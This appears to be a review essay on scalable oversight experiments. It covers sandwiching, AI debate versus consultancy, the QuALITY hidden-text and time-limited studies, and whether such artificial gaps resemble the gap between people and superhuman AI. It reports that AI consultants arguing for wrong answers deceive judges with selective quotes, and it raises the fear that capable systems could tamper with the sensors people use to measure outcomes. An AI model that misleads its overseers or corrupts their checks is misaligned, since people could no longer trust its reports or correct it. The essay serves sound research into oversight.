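# Which artificial capability gaps resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI

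## Why researchers build artificial gaps and what would make one realistic

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Developers shape today's language models partly through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. The method depends on raters who can recognise a good answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

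Researchers have therefore proposed protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a judge gets help from more capable but untrusted systems before deciding whether an answer is correct. The judge is a person or model that knows less, or can do less, than the system that gave the answer. A protocol has to be tested before anyone relies on it. An experimenter scores it by counting how often the judge reaches the right answer, so the experimenter must know the right answer. Nobody can score a protocol this way when a superhuman system's answers can't be checked, because the experimenter can't tell whether a confident judge is right. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a recorded research talk, described the aim as improving on tasks where "we don't even know what it means to do a better job".

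Researchers usually get around this difficulty by studying the problem on tasks where people know the answers and handicapping the judge to recreate a capability gap.

### Sandwiching

The idea in its present form comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which she wrote in a personal capacity while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her starting example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. By default, however, it imitated whatever sort of writer the prompt suggested, and a user who knew less than the model had no obvious way to tell whether it was giving its best advice. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" such a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model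 at the task and one more capable, and then to look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a programming model to the standard that expert engineers achieve, and people who are fluent in English but have only a dictionary for French might try the same with a translation model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. The model has most of that skill or knowledge but cannot be relied on to apply it. The experts have what the non-experts lack, but they only score the result at the end. Until then, the non-experts may use no help from them, including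 anything the experts have written. In the discussion beneath the original post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's equally strict wording, under which no data from the experts may enter the training process. Both rules are strict because, if expert knowledge leaks into the procedure, a good score may reflect the leak.

The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then check whether that conviction was justified. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and run the exercise again. They hope to find a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, since users of a superhuman system would have no experts to correct them.

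In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues scored participants against the stored answers of existing multiple-choice tests instead of using live experts. Lay people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also used stored answers in place of experts, with large language models as both the judges and the models being judged. Stored answers are cheap and quick to use, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that without experts, researchers cannot easily measure the best performance an expert supervisor could have drawn from the model.

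Whether it uses live experts or stored answers, sandwiching only tests questions that some person can already answer, so applying its results to superhuman systems requires an inference. Cotra argues that if a technique lets weaker people match stronger people in several fields and at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail just as a model passes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is reasonable for a short step, but it offers less assurance about a system far beyond the best humans, or one whose advantage over its judge differs in kind from the advantage the experimenters built in. An artificial gap that is easier to bridge than the real one biases the result upward, making the protocol look better than it would be against superhuman AI, while a harder one biases it downward.

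### Debate, consultancy and the measures of success

Debate is the protocol that researchers have tested most often in this way. Two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers, and the judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Its central premise, as Michael and colleagues put it, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and a debater who expects to be exposed has a reason not to make any.

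Michael and colleagues also introduced the standard comparison, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In the assigned version, the experimenters give the adviser the wrong side half the time, so the adviser's support alone tells the judge nothing. Michael and colleagues meant this version as a worst-case model of RLHF, with one persuasive, possibly dishonest source and nobody to contradict it. Kenton and colleagues caution that an adviser who is wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline to beat, and they added an open version in which the adviser picks the side. Debate's lead over consultancy indicates what an opponent adds, but debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no help.

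For that reason experimenters also need the judge's unaided accuracy, which is how often the judge is right without help from the protocol. They need a ceiling as well: the accuracy reached by someone without the artificial handicap. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained the two figures for model judges in a reading test by running a "naive" judge, which saw only the question and the possible answers, and an "expert" judge, which also had the full text. The share of the gap closed then follows:

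share of the gap closed = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − unaided accuracy)

In an invented example, judges working alone answer 50% of two-option questions correctly, the same as guessing. With a protocol they reach 70%, and people without the handicap reach 90%. The protocol has added 20 points to the judges' score, which closes half of the 40-point gap.

Khan and colleagues report this quantity as "performance gap recovered", a term from Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In that paper's experiments, a strong model learns from labels that a weak model produced. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the starting point in such experiments is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. In a debate experiment, the ceiling is the judge's accuracy without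 the handicap. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable, even though the formulas have the same form.

The fraction is only as accurate as the ceiling, which is often an estimate. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated about one question in ten as entirely arguable and about three in a hundred as having a wrong official answer. Counting each arguable question as half right, the researchers put the ceiling at roughly 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not measure a human ceiling. They used the test creators' figure of 89%, which they regarded as a lower bound for their selection of questions. In the invented case above, a ceiling of 80% would raise the share closed from one half to two thirds, and a ceiling of 100% would cut it to two fifths, with no change in the judges' performance.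 The fraction is also unstable when the gap is small. If judges score 86% alone and the ceiling is 90%, a gain of two points closes half the gap.

### The QuALITY questions

Many of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 reading-comprehension questions. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read stories and articles in full and write four-option questions about them. Bowman and colleagues describe a typical story as about 5,000 words long, or 15 to 30 minutes of reading. Two groups of readers then tested each question. Hurried readers had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more to choose an answer, while unhurried readers had no time limit. Roughly half the questions form a hard subset, which unhurried readers got right and most hurried readers missed. When Pang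 and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a time limit, the majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the hard subset.

The questions appeal to experimenters because they allow control. Many of the texts are little-known science fiction stories, so a judge who has not read the story can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, and each question has an official answer for scoring. Debate experiments usually reduce the four options to two, the correct one and a wrong one. The questions are better suited to creating a gap than to representing hard intellectual work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the underlying reading task is not particularly complex.

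### Five kinds of gap

Carro and colleagues also concede that no current experiment fully reproduces the situation for which researchers design oversight protocols, and that every study, including theirs, uses an imperfect proxy. There are five main kinds of proxy. In an information gap, the judge lacks a text or fact that the debaters have, but may reason as well as they do. In a time gap, the judge could solve the task but doesn't have enough time. In a tool gap, the judge lacks a tool that the debaters can use, such as search, code execution or a proof checker. In an expertise gap, the judge lacks the training to solve the task, even with the materials at hand. In a general capability gap, a less able model judges more able ones that have the same information, so a model usually replaces the human judge.

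Some of these methods are as old as sandwiching. In 2021, a commenter on Cotra's post suggested that an easy way to get weak judges was to take people who could do the task and give them too little time or withhold relevant facts. The terminology is less settled. For instance, Michael and colleagues say there is an "expertise gap" when their judges have not read the story, and they describe this as a limited notion of expertise.

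### Five questions to ask of any gap

*Can the judge follow the reasons once shown them?* Debate relies on a judge who can recognise a decisive argument when someone else presents it, even if the judge could not have found it. This will not always be possible. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which probably makes moves that even the best human players could not reliably recognise as good. Michael and colleagues raise the same possibility for debate, where the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge to understand, leaving a stalemate. An experiment in which the judge understands everything the debaters say can show whether a protocol brings out the right reasons, but not what happens when the judge cannot understand them.

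Gaps also differ in whether the judge can check the decisive claims against something trusted. In Go, the final score shows who played better, even if no one understood the moves. In many experiments with QuALITY, debaters can use verified quotes, which software guarantees are word for word from the hidden text, so part of what the judge reads does not depend on a debater's honesty. It is uncertain how much of this support people would have when supervising superhuman AI, and it probably varies by field. Cotra suggests that people could judge some tasks in hindsight, for example by checking a stock-picking model against a year of share prices, but fears that sufficiently capable systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

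Checking helps only if *the judge knows what is missing*. A judge who knows that a particular document exists can ask what it says on a given point and treat an evasive reply as a warning, but one who has never met the concept the answer depends on won't know to ask about it. A commenter on Cotra's post argued that people may not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions about a design, let alone evaluate it. The commenter compared them to a business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve but knows no law, and who must rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the owner's wishes. In the commenter's view, centuries of experience have produced no good solution to this problem, and an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract.

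Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman AI to span mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they argue that experimental gaps should ideally span them too. Michael and colleagues list persuasive skill among the differences their own experiment left out. The number of abilities matters because a judge can often use one to make up for weakness in another. A person who knows nothing about a subject may still notice that a debater's second statement contradicts the first. A judge who is weaker in knowledge, reasoning and resistance to persuasion all at once is much less able to compensate.

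The final question is whether more time alone would close the gap. Supervisors of real systems will be short of time, so limiting a judge's hours is realistic, but money can relieve that shortage by hiring more judges or paying them to work longer. In the original proposal, Cotra asked researchers to show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. A protocol that passes such a test might spare a judge a month of study, but it would have to do something other than save time to help a judge who could not reach the answer with any amount of study.

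## Hiding the text: judges who see only checked quotes

Debate's most encouraging results come from experiments with an information gap. In the study by Michael and colleagues, both debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge could not read. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters.

### Debates between people

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the strongest debaters they could find. Of their 19 participants, twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Participants both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story, since the first debate would have given away part of the plot.

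The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY. The researchers kept only those that readers with no time limit had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, because a single quote might have been enough to answer the others. The wrong answer in each debate was the one readers had most often named as the best distractor.

A session began with the judge reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, which were highlighted in yellow on the judge's screen. The judge replied with questions or doubts and a new pair of probabilities, all visible to the debaters, and both debaters responded. The judge saw neither response until both were in, because the debater with the wrong answer often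 took longer to write and the delay might have revealed who that was. After each round the judge either stopped or continued. Consultancy worked the same way, except that the single adviser had 1,500 characters per turn and 500 for quotes, so a round held as much material as a round of debate.

The scoring rule gave judges a reason to stop. A judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who guesses 50% at the outset scores −1. One who continues twice and ends 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, while one who ends 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Under a logarithmic rule like this, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The penalty for length protects the gap itself. Without it, the debaters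 could go on quoting until the judge had read the whole story. The penalty was small: for a judge who was 90% confident, another round was worth its cost if it would raise that confidence by two percentage points. Debaters earned the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length, since a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have tried to lose quickly.

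Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. With the estimated ceiling of 92.5% and a starting point of 50%, the shares of the gap closed are:

- debate: (84 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50) = 0.80
- consultancy: (74 − 50) ÷ (92.5 − 50) = 0.56

The starting point is assumed, because the study had no group of judges who answered without help. In 91% of debates the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%, which is consistent with guessing, but people can guess better than they think. Khan and colleagues later gave people similar questions with no story and no debate, and those people got 60% right. Starting from 60% would lower the shares to about 0.74 for debate and 0.43 for consultancy. This is only a rough check, because the two studies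 used different sets of questions, but debate still leads.

On average, a debate lasted 2.7 rounds and showed judges only 3.5% of the story, or around 970 characters. Consultancies lasted four rounds and showed judges 5.8%. Judges in consultancies made more mistakes despite seeing more of the story, so the amount of evidence cannot explain debate's advantage.

One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues chose as illustrations shows how a debate can expose a genuine but misleading quote. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the buyers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After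 the opening statements, the judge leaned 70% towards that answer. The opponent then quoted later passages in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, where the authorities find it. The judge also insisted that the first debater quote more of the sale scene, and the longer excerpt showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer used the same quote, nobody supplied the later passages, and the judge did not reach the correct answer.

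Consultancies often failed in this way. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all consultancies where the judge decided wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from such an adviser.

### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in late 2023. Debates ran for three rounds, and each argument was allotted 150 words, or 300 if it came from a consultant. The quote-checking software ignored punctuation and capital letters, and it labelled any quote that still did not match the story as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had the model draft 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade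 the judge.

The main test with human judges used 21 people and 47 questions. The researchers also used language models as judges, the strongest of which was GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows their results alongside those from the human debates.

| Experiment | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling | Share closed by consultancy | Share closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 50% (assumed) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimated) | 0.56 | 0.80 |
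| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (lower bound) | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% (measured) | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The two ceilings of 92.5% match by coincidence. One is an estimate for people, and the other is the score of a model judge that had the full story. The share of 0.97 depends on a ceiling that the researchers considered too low. With a ceiling of 100% it would fall to 0.70, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50% when the consultant is wrong half the time, so part of debate's lead over consultancy in the model-judge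 row comes from how unusually often that judge agreed.

Khan and colleagues also tested how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters improve, which matters more for superhuman AI than any single score. They rated 20 versions of their debaters by how often each won in a tournament, then had each version debate a copy of itself on new questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge reached the correct answer. Greater persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the side with the correct answer more. As consultants became more persuasive, however, they improved most when arguing for wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell.

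The trend covers a limited range of skill. The debaters were models that developers had trained to be honest and helpful, and they sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better against lying AI consultants (87%) than with truthful ones (74%), because the model lied badly. An upward trend among poor and middling liars is weak evidence about excellent ones, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

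Training produced a similar, smaller effect. Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, to win debates against itself, with a model as judge. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training, although nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, and the stronger debaters in the earlier tournament also used more verified quotes. In both studies, debaters that were more persuasive also supplied more evidence, which helps to explain why persuasion and accuracy rose together. The incentive to persuade might produce something other than evidence on a task where nothing can be quoted.

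### Why a hidden text may be unusually easy to bridge

The case for discounting these results begins with the questions, which are all about stories, so the evidence for each right answer is somewhere in the text. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and judged unambiguous. The evidence is also short enough to fit in a debate, as the 970 characters show. A debater can present the decisive fact in a sentence or two, and because the evidence is ordinary prose, the judge needs no training to see why it matters.

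Much of what a very capable system knows may have no such form. Michael and colleagues list an expert's honed intuition, a speaker's knowledge of a language and practical know-how about specialised tasks as examples. Someone who gained such knowledge from thousands of cases may be unable to justify it briefly, or at all. Khan and colleagues make a related point about "parametric knowledge", which a model absorbs in training and stores in its internal numerical settings. This knowledge can't easily be cited by a debater or verified by any particular tool.

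Certifying quotes may matter most. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and debaters could use verified quotes and arguments together, arguments alone, or quotes alone. Accuracy was lower with only arguments than with both, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much higher with only quotes, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side on balance. The researchers kept both in their main experiments because that was more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

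They write that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could "simply create an alternative narrative" in which that answer is correct, and a judge who has not read the story could not discover the fraud. An honest opponent would object, but the judge could then choose between two confident, incompatible accounts only by their plausibility. The results therefore apply most directly to settings where a trusted mechanism can confirm what the debaters cite.

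Other findings suggest that the quotes account for much of the judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. Arnesen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing evidence for both sides from the effect of rebuttal. Across their trained models, a judge who heard a single consultant was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75%, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Full debate, in which each side could respond to the other, gave 77%. Most of the improvement thus came without any rebuttal. Single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, also did as well as two-turn debates, even though the case for debate rests on opponents exposing each other's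 errors.

This pattern supports the interpretation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments come from retrieving evidence. The paper also reports that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Retrieval is still useful, since a supervisor checking a claim against a vast archive needs somebody to find the right page. But a protocol that is good at retrieval could be poor at recognising flaws in reasoning that is already in view.

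The human debates fit this picture less well. Human debaters quoted fewer characters per round than human consultants did (362 against 402), yet their judges were more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent could have refuted it and did not, while a consultant, who has no opponent, must keep producing evidence. If they are right, skilled debaters do more for a judge than find relevant quotes, and the models of 2024 were too weak at rebuttal to show it. This still depends on verified quotes, because the threat of refutation does little to make a claim credible if the judge cannot tell whose quotation is real.

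### Misleading quotes, scattered evidence and total dependence

A verified quote need not mean what the debater claims, as the line about "any disturbance" shows. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set out a stricter standard for evidence from a model that the user does not trust. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. In their example, a conference organiser wants to confirm that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy 100 requirements and the organiser tests one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing, whatever the model says. By this standard, matching quotes against the story is an excellent check for forged quotes, because it catches them all, but it has no chance of exposing real quotes that mislead.

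Judges in consultancies tried to make up for this. In feedback sessions, participants in the study by Michael and colleagues recommended asking the consultant to extend quotes or to show parts of the story that had not yet come up, even ones chosen at random. They also noted that a dishonest consultant could answer a request for contrary evidence by saying that the text contained none. Random requests are slow because a typical story holds about 55 stretches of 500 characters, the consultant's limit for quotes in one round. If a single stretch decides the question, a random request has about a 1 in 55 chance of finding it, while a debating opponent who has read the story can quote it immediately.

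Selective quotation therefore weakens the claim that verified quotes make an information gap easy, but mainly for consultancy. In debate, both sides have the same text, and each can supply what the other leaves out. This would be harder to arrange outside the laboratory, because it requires an opponent who knows where the missing evidence is and has an incentive to reveal it, as well as a record that neither debater can alter.

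A second objection is that some answers do not rest on any one passage. A question about a character's gradual change of heart might depend on dozens of small details. Khan and colleagues reviewed every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 26% of these debates, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A debate could fall into both categories. Michael and colleagues put 4% of the debates their judges got wrong in the second category. So the information gap is harder for some questions than for others, and debaters struggle when quotes cannot establish the answer.

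These percentages describe only the failures, however. Neither team reports how many of the correctly judged questions were also hard to demonstrate, so we can't tell from these figures how often judges get such questions wrong. But these questions caused few errors overall. Human judges were wrong in 12% of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, so the 26% amounts to about three debates in every hundred. The most likely explanation is that QuALITY contains few questions of this kind, especially once the researchers have removed those on which careful readers disagree. If questions about superhuman work depend more often on scattered or unstated evidence, these results overstate how well judges would do on them.

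The strongest reply is that this gap is harsher than most real ones. The judge knows nothing about the story and can learn about it only from two parties, one of whom is arguing for a falsehood. Supervisors of an AI system would normally have some relevant knowledge and could look things up, run a test or ask a colleague. The experimenters chose this condition deliberately. Khan and colleagues explain that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from personal knowledge, which makes it hard to see whether the debate helped. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same design, argues that it forces the judge to decide on the quality of the arguments alone, so the outcome depends more on reasoning skill. The better results with quotes alone cast some doubt on the claim about reasoning skill, since they suggest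 that finding good passages may matter more than reasoning about them.

Total dependence on the debaters does lower the scores in one way, because the judge cannot find an important passage that the debater with the correct answer overlooks. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistakes in their debates at least partly to that debater's poor use of evidence, and Khan and colleagues attributed 67% in theirs. A judge with even limited access to the story might have caught some of these omissions, and better debaters would make fewer of them, so the scores are biased downward to that extent.

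Ignorance also makes the judge's task simpler in one way. A judge who has never heard of Pashkov has no loyalties or theories about him to give up. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges began with no strong opinions, and that they did not test whether debate could overcome existing views or confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Real supervisors will often hold mistaken views about the question, and a dishonest system could appeal to those views. Even with these judges, in 29% of the debates they judged wrongly, a debater played to a false intuition the judge held.

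The reply from dependence also conflates the width of a gap with the difficulty of crossing it. Hiding the text creates a very wide gap, because judges start close to chance, but it may be easy to cross, because a few verified sentences can close most of it. The low starting point also leaves plenty of room for a protocol to show an improvement. A supervisor of superhuman AI might start with a narrower gap, thanks to years of relevant knowledge, but have no short piece of evidence that would close it.

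The researchers disagree about how well a hidden text represents the real problem. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the text comes closer to judging systems "much more knowledgeable than oneself" than the earlier method of letting judges skim the same stories for ninety seconds. Arnesen and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2023 study, doubt that access to a text is the best proxy for gaps in abilities such as reasoning. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different advantages an AI system might have. If the system's advantage is having read a large, trustworthy record, such as an archive or a body of scientific literature, the experiments are a fair small-scale model. Even then, Khan and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold when the evidence is much larger than a short story.

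If the advantage lies in reasoning or in knowledge that nobody can write down, the experiments probably make debate look better than it would be. How much better depends on what could replace verified quotes. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematical debates and experimental data for debates about physics. A program that checks formal proofs could also verify claims about a theorem, as string matching verifies quotes from a story. Each would give the judge something to trust besides the debaters. It is much harder to say what could replace verified quotes in a debate about a forecast or a judgement about strategy.

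## Limiting time: judges who may read the text for ninety seconds

Before the hidden-text debates, researchers ran two experiments that used the same kind of question but handicapped judges less. Judges could open the whole story but had little time to read it. Arguments for the two answers did not make the judges more accurate. How much this counts against debate depends on how a time limit affects judges.

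### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY passages in full. For each question, the writers produced one argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the passage, each up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

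The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. The story then appeared, with whatever help their condition allowed, and they could click on a snippet to go to its place in the text. When the time ran out, only the question and answers stayed on screen, and the judges had 30 seconds to choose. Ninety seconds is between a twentieth and a tenth of the time a full reading takes.

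The table shows how often judges were right, with columns separating the questions by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled hurried readers in earlier tests, some were considered the best distractor by careful readers, and about half met both criteria.

| Available during the 90 seconds | Had fooled hurried readers only | Best distractor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
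| Story alone | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by four to ten points. Adding arguments to the snippets lowered it by two to five points, which the researchers interpreted as no clear effect. If the ceiling is near the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated for similar questions, snippets closed about 22% of the gap in the last column, and snippets with arguments closed 15%. Debate over a hidden text closed about 80%, although from a much lower starting point.

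Changing the time limit made little difference to accuracy. In a pilot with different judges, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy was almost the same at each. Judges with 120 seconds did slightly worse than those with 90. In the main experiment, most judges stopped early. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

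The pay may help to explain this. Judges received 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. The researchers chose this split to discourage guessing, but it also rewarded speed. Not counting time spent on the question beforehand, a judge who took 60 seconds and was right 65% of the time would earn $24.60 an hour, while one who used all 90 seconds and was always right would earn $22. The handicap therefore depended partly on how much effort judges thought an answer was worth, which a longer limit would not have changed.

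### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The two arguments in this experiment were written independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other. The researchers suspected that debaters might need to respond to each other, so in a follow-up later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments.

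Judges also got more time. In a pilot without a time limit, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening material, 56 more on the counter-arguments and another 117 once they could see the story. The main experiment used the 16 best judges from the pilot. They had up to five minutes for each of two judgments, one before the counter-arguments appeared and one after, and had the story and snippets throughout. For comparison, they also judged questions without arguments.

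Judges could abstain, and under the "simple" incentive this was worthwhile only when they were less than 60% sure. They were right 74.8% of the time at both judgments without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. They were wrong about 17% of the time without arguments and 20 to 21% with them, and they abstained on the rest. A second incentive made abstaining worthwhile below 75% confidence. Judges then gave wrong answers about 13 or 14% of the time, with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either incentive, though a study with so few judges could have missed a modest effect.

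Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten, each type averaged above seven, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the other side. They suspected that some of the difficulty came from questions of interpretation, such as what a story's mood is, where a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer.

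### How a clock can hide a protocol's value

A judge who can read the story under a time limit must split that time between the story and the debate. Reading an argument leaves less time to search the story, so an argument can raise the score only if it helps the judge more than the reading it replaces.

In an invented example, a judge has 90 seconds, and each second of searching adds half a percentage point to the chance of finding the passage that settles the question. A judge who finds it answers correctly, and one who does not has to guess. Searching for the full 90 seconds gives a 45% chance of finding it, so the judge's accuracy is:

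0.45 + (0.55 × 0.50) = 72.5%

Suppose the judge also receives two arguments that take 60 seconds to read. They are useful, because a judge who reads them without finding the passage is right 65% of the time instead of 50%. But only 30 seconds remain for searching, which gives a 15% chance of finding the passage:

0.15 + (0.85 × 0.65) = 70.3%

The experimenter would measure a drop in accuracy of about two points, even though the same arguments would raise the accuracy of a judge with no access to the story by 15 points. If the timer paused while the judge read the arguments, accuracy would rise to 80.8%. The arguments would avoid lowering accuracy under the time limit only if a judge relying on them alone would be right about 68% of the time.

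Something like this probably happened in the 90-second experiment. Two 500-character arguments come to about 170 words, which take roughly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, yet adding them raised the median time by only three seconds. Judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on something else. Snippets also take time to read, but they are part of the story and show the judge where to look, which would explain why they helped when the arguments did not.

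The time limit is a weaker explanation for the follow-up. At the pilot judges' median pace, the opening material and the story together took a little over three of the five minutes allowed, and the arguments still did not help. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for their own more favourable result: the judges decided when each debate ended, they could question the debaters, and they could not read the story at all. Judges who can look things up themselves have less to gain from an argument, even when they have time to read it.

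Judges in these experiments have to split their limited time between the arguments and the source, which biases the measured benefit of debate downward. The results are good evidence that short written arguments add little when a judge can spend a few minutes with the source, but poor evidence about how much debate could help a judge who can't read the source.

### A gap that another hour would close

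The nature of the gap creates a bias in the other direction. A hurried reader of a science fiction story already has every concept needed to answer and knows that only the unread pages are missing. With another hour, the reader could finish them and, in most cases, answer correctly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a judge with a deeper problem than lack of time. Two debaters are arguing over a proof that runs to thousands of pages and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. One says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know what most of the words mean. Another hour with the proof would help little without years of training, and even training would not help with concepts that no person yet has. A protocol that worked for hurried readers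 could fail here, so success under a time limit would tend to overstate how well the protocol would work against superhuman AI.

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without understanding the concepts in it. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. One of them then denies that the object is unique. A judge who understands none of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from what the debaters agreed. But this works only when the dispute can be reduced to a step of formal logic, and Irving and colleagues note that people often reason with complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise.

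### Limited computation as a model of the gap

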